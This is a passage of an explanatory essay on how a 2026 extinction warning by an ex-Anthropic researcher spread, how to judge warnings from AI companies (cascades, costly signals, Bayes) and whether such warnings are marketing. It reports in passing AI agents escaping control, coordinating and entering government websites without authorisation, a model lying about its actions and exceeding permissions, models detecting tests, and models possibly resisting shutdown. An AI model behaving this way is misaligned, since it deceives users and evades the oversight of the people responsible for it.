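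According to paddo, the endorsements were decisive. When earlier researchers resigned, their former colleagues mostly kept quiet. This time senior people replied that the man was right, which turned one person's claim into something closer to a disclosure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* likewise described the warning as "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger had backed it. This can't be confirmed from the published view counts, because they begin at 70 million, and Hubinger seems to have replied before then. The July signers were also current staff, some of them more senior than Hubinger, so if endorsement made the difference, it was endorsement by a named person who put a number on the chance of everyone dying.

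Lichtenberg gives more weight to the public mood. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before the post, 64% of respondents did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Fear for jobs added to the resentment, and midterm elections were two months away. This explanation fits the weak response to Hinton in 2023 and to Sharma, who resigned just as opinion began to turn. It fits the July letter less well, since the public mood was much the same then. It also does not explain why someone who objects to a power bill would believe warnings of human extinction. Such a person may simply be more willing to listen to anyone who accuses the industry of recklessness.

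The models had also changed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which dried out during 2026 as AI made mathematical breakthroughs and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The July letter counts against this explanation too, since the attack was already public by then, but the worst details came out later. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and that outsiders did not learn until August that events had been much worse than the company's first account implied. They campaign against superintelligence and have every reason to stress such incidents, but their dates make the explanation more plausible, because the public had heard only about a break-in in July and by September had heard that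 agents coordinated with one another for months.

The remaining explanation is luck, together with some planning. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, saw what appeared to be a coordinated effort by a like-minded movement. Lambert agreed that Coxon had arranged the newspaper story and suspected that he had asked campaigners for help. But Lambert considered this normal practice and thought nobody involved had expected the result. That seems right, because publicists routinely arrange exclusives, and planning may explain the strong first hour but may not explain the 100 million views that followed.

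The public mood and the summer's incidents can explain why a warning caught on in September and not in February, but not why it was this one. Unlike the July signers, Coxon had given up a job, wrote bluntly about death instead of asking for policy tools, and got a reply from Hubinger. He may also have had better luck with X's algorithm. A single case can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

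### Two kinds of cascade

Luck can matter so much because attention attracts more attention. Lichtenberg applied two theories of how this happens. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called one of them an availability cascade, in which belief in a danger grows although nobody learns anything new about it. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so a vivid claim makes the danger seem more likely to those who hear it. Some of them repeat the claim, and journalists report that people are talking about it. Someone who has met the claim five times in a day, from what look like five sources, finds it more plausible still and passes it on. Others join in because staying silent has begun to look callous.

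An information cascade can happen among people who reason perfectly well, even without vividness or social pressure. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of five people has a private clue that is right two times out of three. They announce in turn whether they think the claim is true. Each person hears the earlier announcements but sees only their own clue. A person who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by their own clue.

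| Person | Private clue | Has heard | Announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Nothing | True |
| 2 | True | One "true" | True |
| 3 | False | Two "true" | True |
| 4 | False | Three "true" | True |
| 5 | False | Four "true" | True |

The first two people announce what their clues suggest. The third has a clue for "false" but can work out that the first two both had clues for "true". With two clues against one, the claim has a two-in-three chance of being true, so the third person sensibly announces "true". The fourth realises that the third would have said "true" with either clue, and so learns nothing from that announcement. The fourth therefore has the same two clues against one and makes the same choice, as does everyone who follows. All five people announce "true" even though most of the clues in the table point to "false", and further announcements would add no evidence.

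In this example, the cascade still settles on the correct answer four times out of five, while one person relying on one clue would be right two times out of three. The first two clues have a 4/9 chance of both being right and a 1/9 chance of both being wrong. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next two people start afresh with the same odds. If all thousand people had shown one another their clues, they would almost never have been wrong.

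A cascade can thus spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the crowd doesn't show whether the claim is true. In *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026), published five days after Coxon's post, a programmer recalls starting a false alarm as a student. The programmer walked into a packed computer room with friends and announced, as a prank, that a virus was spreading. People pulled out cables, screamed and ran, and the pranksters could not stop the panic.

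Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI 185 preference cascade*, proposed a third mechanism, a preference cascade, in which people already hold a belief but hide it until they see others admit to it. On this account, Coxon persuaded few people but made it safer to say that AI might kill everyone. Mowshowitz thought the cascade had started before Coxon resigned. This explanation fits the Anthropic staff better than the other two do, because Hubinger and Marks described views that they and their colleagues already held.

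Their statements are good evidence for Coxon's central claim, that people who build AI sincerely fear it, because they were describing themselves and people they work with. They are much weaker evidence that the fear is justified. Researchers at one company see the same results and talk to one another, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than three independent opinions. Lambert thought Coxon was sincere, but he also thought that staff at the leading companies, above all Anthropic, worked with a "religious energy" that distorted their judgement. He took AI-caused disasters such as attacks on infrastructure seriously, but considered the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing.

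### The missing documents

The later members of an information cascade add no evidence, so one solid public fact can overturn the cascade or properly support it. Several journalists complained that Coxon had supplied no such fact. Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had shared no emails or screenshots, identified no project that someone could shut down and named no leader who should resign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that it would lead to more fear and bad policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News wrote that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because he had revealed nothing about their practices that the public didn't already know.

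Coxon largely conceded the point in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He gave some details from inside the company, including that its models routinely notice when researchers are testing them and that he sometimes found its paranoia about OpenAI and China excessive. None of this amounts to misconduct, so Krietzberg was right, and the word "whistleblower", which both Axios and Sacks used, doesn't fit.

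The critics asked for proof of wrongdoing, but Coxon had mainly alleged that well-meaning people were taking an intolerable risk because each feared that a rival would take it first. Incriminating emails, or the lack of them, would not settle whether he was right. The best available evidence was testimony from other insiders, and Marks provided it in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. He gave the same reasons for carrying on, a mixture of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible developers. Forlini was not entirely fair in writing that Coxon had left everyone without a remedy, since he had mentioned pacing agreements and a temporary ban, although he did not explain how either would work. She did see some value in the vagueness, because it might encourage other researchers to speak up without having to prove a case.

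Others questioned whether he was qualified to judge. The political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise at so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, on top of his time at OpenAI. He had worked on making models more capable, not safer. These are fair reasons to discount his view of Anthropic's safety work, but they mattered much less once the company's head of alignment science agreed with him. Coxon also said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gained nothing by talking up the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

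None of this helps an outsider judge the extinction risk. Axios' editors told readers that such warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but urged officials to take them seriously because the people giving them had seen unreleased models.

### October to December

The warnings became more concrete over the autumn. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that at the end of September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A successor came out in November. That month, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei followed his call for a slowdown with proposals for legislation. He wanted the government to have the power to block risky training, and suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build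 the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

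In September Coxon had described his colleagues' fears about what future systems would do, but the employees in the November report were worried about existing models that their companies had tested. Their claim is easier to check in principle, since an outside evaluator with access could repeat the tests, whereas nobody can measure a 10% chance of extinction. But the public still had to take the insiders' word for it. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again urged a ban on superintelligence, but Congress had not passed one.

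## When a warning from an interested party deserves belief

Very few people can test an unreleased AI model, so everyone else has to judge the person warning them about it. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how listeners make that judgement. Economists have worked out when listeners should believe a speaker who knows more than they do and gains from being believed.

### Two ways a speaker can be biased

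AI developers know their unreleased models better than any outsider does, so doubts about their credibility mostly concern trustworthiness rather than expertise.

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested how much trust in a source matters on its own. They gave Yale students articles on four disputed questions, attributing the same text to different sources. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% considered trustworthy. Across all four topics, a net 23% of readings moved the student's opinion towards the article when it carried a trusted name, against 7% when it carried a distrusted one. For the submarine article the figures were 36% and zero. Students learned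 the facts about equally well either way, so they had evidently read the distrusted articles but refused to be persuaded. Their scepticism faded over the next four weeks, as they came to separate what they had read from who had written it. The main results come from only 61 students and concern questions far less frightening than extinction, but they suggest that a warning people dismiss at first may still influence them later.

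Listeners also ask why a speaker took a position. In a study by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, participants read about a small town whose main industry was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of strict environmental measures. Some participants learned whether the lawyer had previously worked with industry or with environmentalists. Others learned whether the audience consisted of company workers or of environmentalists and people who lived off tourism. According to Wood's summary in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), the speech was less persuasive when it matched the lawyer's past or pleased the crowd. When it went against either, participants could explain it only by the facts about the river, and they gave it more weight.

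Some participants thought the lawyer was trying to please the crowd, which the researchers called a reporting bias, and judged the speech insincere. Others thought that years among environmentalists had biased the lawyer's view, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. These participants judged the speech sincere but still doubted that it was right.

People suspect AI developers of both reporting bias and knowledge bias. It would be reporting bias if a chief executive exaggerated the danger to impress investors. Knowledge bias might lead a researcher to sincerely overestimate the danger, because they joined an AI company believing in the enormous power of AI and spend every day with colleagues who agree. Proof that a developer is sincere would rule out only reporting bias.

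Speaking against one's interest doesn't always make a speaker more persuasive, either. Wood noted that several experiments had failed to find this effect, and predicted that it would disappear when the speaker's position was very far from the listener's. Someone who finds the idea of human extinction absurd may look for a hidden motive in anyone who predicts it, even if the prediction seems to hurt the speaker.

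### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. A driver gives up nothing by saying "I'm turning left," but a passenger has good reason to believe it because neither wants a crash. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker whose interests match the listener's can reveal everything, while talk between people with directly opposed interests conveys no information.

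*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in the cases in between, where the speaker is only partly self-interested, the speaker can tell the listener roughly but not exactly what is true. The message becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose a danger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The speaker knows its level and wants precautions 0.1 higher than the danger warrants, while the listener wants precautions that match it. If the listener believed every number the speaker reported, the speaker would always add 0.1. The listener would learn to subtract it, the speaker would add more, and the numbers would soon be meaningless.

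The listener can still believe two vague messages: "low" for any danger below 0.3 and "high" for any above it. The listener responds with precautions at the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A speaker who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 would like precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so speakers do better by saying "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. If the speaker wanted precautions 0.25 or more above the true danger, the listener would learn nothing even from these two messages.

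AI developers share the public's interest in avoiding extinction, since they and their families would die too. But they may also gain if the public overrates the power of their products. If both interests shape their warnings, a listener might reasonably conclude that the danger is not negligible, while giving little weight to an exact figure such as 10%.

A speaker can make a message more credible by giving something up to send it. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) and later shared a Nobel prize for work on markets in which one side knows more than the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described the better-informed side as taking "costly actions" to make its information credible. In Spence's example, the action is getting an education. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but employers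 can't tell them apart. Suppose also that a certain amount of education takes effort equivalent to 0.75 for the able worker and 1.5 for the less able one. If employers pay 2 to people with that education and 1 to everyone else, getting it raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worth the effort only for the able worker. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

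Education works as a signal because one worker finds it harder than the other does. If both found it equally hard, both would get it or neither would, no matter how hard it was. A car maker's warranty works the same way, because a firm that knew its cars were bad would expect repairs to ruin it. So a large sacrifice by an AI company proves little if a company that didn't believe its own warning would have made the same sacrifice.

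In a 2023 brief, CSET applied this theory to AI and described several kinds of costly signal. A company can spend money at the outset, for instance on testing facilities, or accept continuing costs, such as regular inspection. It can also make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. One of CSET's examples is Anthropic's early decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar. Anthropic lost potential customers by waiting, whether or not the delay slowed anyone else down.

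### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the cost matters. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

A listener starts out 5% confident that insiders at an AI company have strong evidence of grave danger. The listener thinks a company with such evidence would warn the public with 90% probability. A company without it might also warn, out of excessive caution, a wish for publicity or honest error, and the listener puts that probability at 60%. A company could also take a costly step, such as giving up a year's revenue. The listener thinks the probability of this is 30% if the company has strong evidence and 2% if it doesn't.

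Imagine 1,000 such companies. On the listener's starting belief, 50 of them hold strong evidence and 950 don't.

| What the company does | Of 50 with strong evidence | Of 950 without it | Chance that a company doing this has strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 45 | 570 | 7% |
| Issues no warning | 5 | 380 | 1% |
| Takes the costly step | 15 | 19 | 44% |
| Does not take it | 35 | 931 | 4% |

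A company with strong evidence is only one and a half times as likely to issue a warning as a company without it, so the warning raises the listener's confidence that the company has strong evidence from 5% to only about 7%. The costly step raises it to about 44%, because a company with strong evidence is 15 times as likely to take that step, although most such companies don't. A listener who can't estimate any of the other probabilities should at least ask what a company without strong evidence would have done.

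When a warning is weak evidence of danger, silence can be stronger evidence of safety. In the example, a company's failure to warn lowers the listener's confidence that the danger is real from 5% to about 1%. Someone who dismisses every warning as marketing, but would have been reassured by silence, is being inconsistent.

Hearing the same warning from several AI companies adds less evidence than it seems to. Five independent warnings would together raise the probability that the warning is true from 5% to about 29%, but AI companies share research, staff and commercial motives, so their warnings would raise it by less.

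### An admission that is also an advertisement

The more a company gains by warning, the more often a listener will expect it to warn without strong evidence. Most companies gain nothing by warning about their products. A cigarette maker who admits that smoking causes cancer doesn't make cigarettes more attractive, so smokers have good reason to believe the admission.

AI is unusual because the same ability can make a model both dangerous and valuable. A model that can break into any bank's computers can also find the security holes that the bank needs to repair, and a system able to outwit humanity could presumably also do useful work such as accounting. When a developer warns of extinction, a listener who expects companies to call their products safe takes the warning as a confession and is inclined to believe it, while one who expects companies to boast takes it as a boast. Both are using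 the reasoning that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken observed, and they disagree only about where the company's interest lies.

The timing of the warnings adds to the doubt. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reported in June 2026 that both companies were sharpening their warnings about AI that designs its own successors, in the same month that they announced preliminary filings to sell shares to the public. An investor might take such a warning as a forecast of growth, but the warning could also frighten customers away or lead to regulation that cuts profits. In Sobel and Crawford's model, the listener knows which way the speaker is biased and can correct for it. Outsiders can't make that correction here because they can't tell which effect is larger.

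Admissions that a model deceives people, is unreliable or has failed tests deserve more belief than statements about how powerful it is, even from the same company. "Our model is so powerful that it frightens us" is good advertising, but a company has little reason to invent a statement like "Our model lies to customers about what it has done."

### What an insincere company would have done

An employee who resigns over safety gives up pay and sometimes shares. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares vested. Someone who wanted only attention could have waited, collected the shares and made the same speech. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had presumably kept their shares. A public resignation can also bring fame or a job at a competitor, which may offset some of the lost income. Resigning is still good evidence of what the employee believes, but it isn't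 evidence that the employer is sincere, because the employer has lost only a member of staff.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it gave up a product that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and that it went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe. These admissions are fairly believable because they are unflattering to OpenAI.

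But a company with no fear of extinction might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers don't want software that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, and some would sue. The sacrifice was also limited. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and Zeff reported that the company expected its future models to be even more capable. The decision shows that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, but it is weak evidence about whether the company's leaders expect a catastrophe.

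The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Pausing training is potentially a much stronger signal than skipping a release, because it also delays every later model, but how strong depends on how long the pause lasts. A company under pressure from politicians, with a White House meeting days away, might pause for a week or two just to look responsible, but it would be unlikely to pause for six months.

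Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview is harder to interpret, because the company gave the model's power as its reason. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model, which it did not intend to release. The decision cost Anthropic sales, but it also showed future customers what was coming, so an insincere company might have thought it worthwhile.

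**Asking for binding rules.** A company that only wanted to look responsible would ask for rules that were vague, far off or unlikely to pass, or that mainly burdened smaller competitors. Some of the industry's requests fit that description. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI worldwide, provided no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star reported that this condition was widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development "if necessary", much as it had in 2023.

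Amodei's later request for government power to block risky training is more specific, and it would bind Anthropic. But Anthropic would give up less under such a rule than by stopping alone, because a rule that holds everyone back equally lets the leading company keep its lead. The request would be more credible if Anthropic campaigned for a particular bill that would burden it more than its rivals, or followed the proposed rules before any law required it to.

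In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned a promise to pause development or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Its new policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't commit to by itself. A public promise makes a company more believable only if breaking it would hurt the company, and breaking this one didn't stop Anthropic from later planning a very large share sale. Listeners should therefore give less weight to any company's next voluntary promise. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) anticipated this kind of problem, asking how incentives to fake good deeds change what those deeds mean.

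If a company warns that AI could cause human extinction but continues to build it, that is some evidence that the warning is insincere, because a sincere company might stop and an insincere one certainly wouldn't. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a sincere company would be to stop. If the chance is one in five, the evidence is weak, because four out of five sincere companies would also continue. If a sincere company would almost certainly stop, continuing is close to proof that the company doesn't mean what it says.

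### Sincere and mistaken

All these tests concern what people believe, and people can sacrifice a great deal for a false belief. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller were so sure that Christ would return that October that they left their crops unharvested.

A knowledge bias weakens even an expensive signal. The worked example assumed that only 2% of companies without strong evidence would take the costly step. If AI companies attract people who are already convinced of the danger, so that 10% would take it, then 95 companies without strong evidence would do so instead of 19. Seeing a company take the step would then raise the listener's confidence from 5% to only 14%.

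Evidence that outsiders can check doesn't have this weakness. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie, because listeners can verify what they say. The security flaws that Mythos found were close to this second kind, since programmers could examine them, but nobody can examine a 10% chance of extinction within ten years that way. Some statements fall in between because nobody can fully check them but they are risky to falsify, such as what a company tells investors before selling shares. Even there, lawyers have an incentive to list every conceivable danger, because companies get sued for the risks they leave out.

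Independent tests could tell the public more about the danger from AI than another resignation from an AI company could, although testers would still have to infer what later models might do from how today's models behave.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Many people are convinced that AI developers don't really think their work might kill everyone. They argue that nobody who really thought so would keep doing the work, because their own children could die too.

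The usual reply is that stopping would not remove the danger. Suppose a company's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if they keep building and 12% if they leave the field to less careful rivals. They could be terrified by the 10% and still conclude that carrying on is safer. One case from earlier in 2026 gives this reply some support. Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut back its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. But the case shows only that rivals are willing to step in, because buying another company's existing product is much easier than replacing a leading research company.

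People also knowingly accept more risk than the argument assumes. Someone might sincerely believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and think it worth taking to cure cancer, or to become very rich and famous. The public might find such a person more alarming than a liar, because that person would be gambling with other people's lives as well as their own.

So continuing to build doesn't prove that developers are lying. But the reply has a serious weakness, because it depends entirely on the 12%. If a company's presence makes its rivals hurry, its departure might lower the risk to 8%, and by the same reasoning it should leave. Nobody has measured this effect, and the people estimating it would lose their jobs and fortunes if the answer were 8%. They may be honest and still arrive at the number that suits them. Any company can also give this reply, including one that cares only about profit.

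The claim that a company builds dangerous AI only because its rivals would do so anyway can be checked by outsiders. Such a company should go no faster than it must to keep up, and should regard the most dangerous steps as regrettable. OpenAI's behaviour fits this poorly. In June 2026 it predicted that AI would be able to design and train its successors by March 2028, the development that OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings centred on, and The Star reported that OpenAI treated it as a goal. Anthropic sounded more worried, but both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks. Fear of rivals is probably one real motive among several, and ambition and money would probably keep these companies building for some time without it. An enforceable agreement that bound every serious competitor, including those in China, would be a much better test, because a company that had continued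 only out of fear of its rivals would have no reason to oppose it.

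## Accusations of marketing, regulatory capture and distraction, and the replies

People distrust the AI companies' warnings for different reasons. Some think the warnings are advertising. Others think the companies want regulation that would burden smaller rivals more than themselves, a form of regulatory capture. Still others think that talk of extinction, whatever its motive, distracts lawmakers and the public from harm that AI is already doing. The first two accusations are about motive, so evidence that a speaker is sincere counts against them. It doesn't count against the third, because a sincere warning can still distract people.

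### Fear as advertising

In the Los Angeles Times in 2023, the journalist Brian Merchant argued that AI companies' warnings serve as marketing. He wrote that scaring off customers is not a concern "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* pairs this argument with an older one about Facebook. When critics claimed that manipulation on Facebook had decided elections, Joseph Bernstein replied that their alarm supported the company's sales pitch, since advertisers would pay well for that much influence. Douglas Rushkoff, who had accused the signatories of the 2023 statement of bluffing, blamed the coverage of AI on sincere fear as well as marketing, citing "hype, ill-will, marketing, and paranoia", according to Popular Science.

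In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* applied the marketing argument to system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, failures and safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped to produce it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others then retold the story. The article suggested that such frightening accounts may be "the best advertising money can't buy". This is better evidence than most critics offer because it identifies a specific omission that made a product look more capable than it was, although the omission could also have been due to carelessness.

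Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls AI companies' warnings about their own technology "doom trolling". In a June 2026 New York Times essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he asked readers to imagine Ford reporting that its pickup trucks might start bursting into flames and that the company could do nothing about it. He suggested that AI companies might want to make their technology look powerful before selling shares, or to attract engineers from a Silicon Valley culture that takes doom seriously. He did not claim to know that they were insincere. In a blog post, *Dear AI Companies*, he argued that a company that believes its own warnings must stop work immediately and try to stop everyone else, and that one that doesn't believe them is exploiting the anxiety of millions.

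In January 2026, Amodei published an essay on five kinds of catastrophic danger from AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. That spring, The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argued that the timing was no coincidence and that the essay was "a pitch deck too."

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic publishes warnings often. If a company published one prominent warning every 30 days, a funding round on a randomly chosen day would fall within 17 days of the latest warning more than half the time. Investors also usually need longer than 17 days to agree on a deal of that size, so they had probably started negotiating before the essay came out. The essay may still have helped to close the deal.

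The people who give the warnings also have a lot of money at stake. The same article reports that OpenAI let current and former employees sell shares, and that more than 600 of them made $6.6 billion, an average of roughly $11 million each. People with that much to gain from a high valuation are not necessarily lying about the power of AI, but they are hardly neutral judges of it.

In the AFP report that The Star carried in June, Gary Marcus said the companies' talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address the public backlash against AI. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) Marcus thinks the companies were trying to calm people, whereas Merchant thinks they profit by frightening them. Both could be right about different statements. But if a critic counts both alarming and reassuring statements as marketing, nothing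 the companies say could count against the charge.

### What the warnings did to investment, sales and hiring

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reported how people who follow the industry for investors reacted. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He added that this kind of attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the tour on which a company presents itself to investors. But Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some of his peers feared that the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company at shareholders' expense.

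Investors' indifference to the warnings doesn't show that they disbelieve them. If shares in an AI company and shares in a supermarket would each otherwise be worth $110 next year, a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by then lowers the expected value of each to $99. Extinction would wipe out every investment equally, so it gives investors no reason to prefer one over another. A slowdown, by contrast, would hurt some companies much more than others.

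Markets reacted more to talk of slowing down than to talk of extinction. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that shares in AI-related companies around the world fell on the Monday after Amodei's September essay. A newsletter article, *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein), also found unease among some of the two companies' customers. One day's share prices are weak evidence, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares. But the reaction makes sense, since a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can help sell it, while a promise to improve it more slowly gives buyers less to look forward to. Anyone who treats the September essay as an advertisement has to explain why it includes that promise.

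Perhaps investors didn't believe the promise. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, said investors would have reason to worry only if the companies gave up their listings, stopped buying computing power and stopped training models, which none of them had offered to do. In the 11 months to August 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend $517 billion on computing power.

The warnings have also hurt Anthropic. In June 2026, after the company released a safeguarded version of Mythos, the Trump administration cited national security and put the models on an export-control list. Anthropic temporarily had to disable access to them. Newport saw this partly as the government calling Anthropic's bluff. If Anthropic intended its warnings purely as publicity, it badly misjudged how the government would react.

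Critics suggest that AI developers issue warnings to help with hiring, which is plausible, but they give no figures. Many researchers want to work where colleagues take the danger seriously, so warnings may well attract them. But these researchers can also become a liability to their employer, as Coxon's resignation showed.

### Selling shares in a company that warns of extinction

OpenAI and Anthropic began preparing share sales in June 2026, which gave critics another reason to distrust the warnings. That month, Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as "so good that they're bad".

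The two companies then made different decisions about listing. On the day in September that Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman said that a listing would be "ill-advised" and put OpenAI's off until at least 2027. The delay is some evidence against the claim that he was stoking fear to sell shares, but OpenAI's revenue growth had disappointed over the summer, so he also had a commercial reason to wait.

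Anthropic devoted several pages of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, to "existential risks to humanity". It also warned there that some models might resist being shut down, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'*. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, reported that these risks came first on the list. Before the prospectus appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried drafting such a passage. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report that the prospectus would also discuss public hostility to AI. Anthropic thus presented fear of AI to investors as a threat to its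 business, although lawyers have their own reasons to list every danger.

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). That was less than the $2 trillion many had expected, but a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia had just unsettled investors, so the price does not show what effect the extinction warnings had. The offering does show that a company can put extinction at the top of its list of risks and still raise a record amount.

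### The report about nervous bankers

According to one story, bankers told AI companies to soften their language before selling shares. The State of AI published it in June 2026 in *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026). The headline refers to bankers, but the article names none, and its text refers instead to investors, who had supposedly asked founders off the record to stop terrifying customers. The article attributes this to Newport, whose Times essay and blog post contain nothing like it. He may have said it elsewhere, but the story remains a rumour unless someone finds the source.

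OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, publicly asked for calmer language. In April 2026 he told Fortune that AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about the technology (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*). Industry leaders were facing personal attacks at the time, which would be reason enough for his request even if no banker was involved.

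Warnings about job losses did soften before the planned listings. In 2025, Amodei had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. By 2026, he and Altman had conceded that their predictions of mass job losses were wrong. Analysts quoted in Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* linked the change to the need to attract large investors, but the two men also had good reason to change their minds because the predicted losses had not appeared.

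The State of AI had predicted that the companies would quietly drop the vocabulary of fear as the share sales approached, but the extinction warnings did not soften. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and when he opened trading on the Nasdaq in November, he told the audience that Anthropic's "most difficult safety work lies ahead of us". Within two weeks, with the money already raised, he sent Congress new proposals. The marketing theory's most specific prediction failed, though the theory could still be right, since Anthropic still has customers to impress and will want more capital.

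### Which came first, the fear or the company?

The usual defence against the charge of marketing is that many people who warn of extinction have no AI model to sell, including Bengio and, since he left Google, Hinton. This shows that AI companies didn't invent the fear to sell their products, but their chief executives may still repeat it as advertising, even if it is true.

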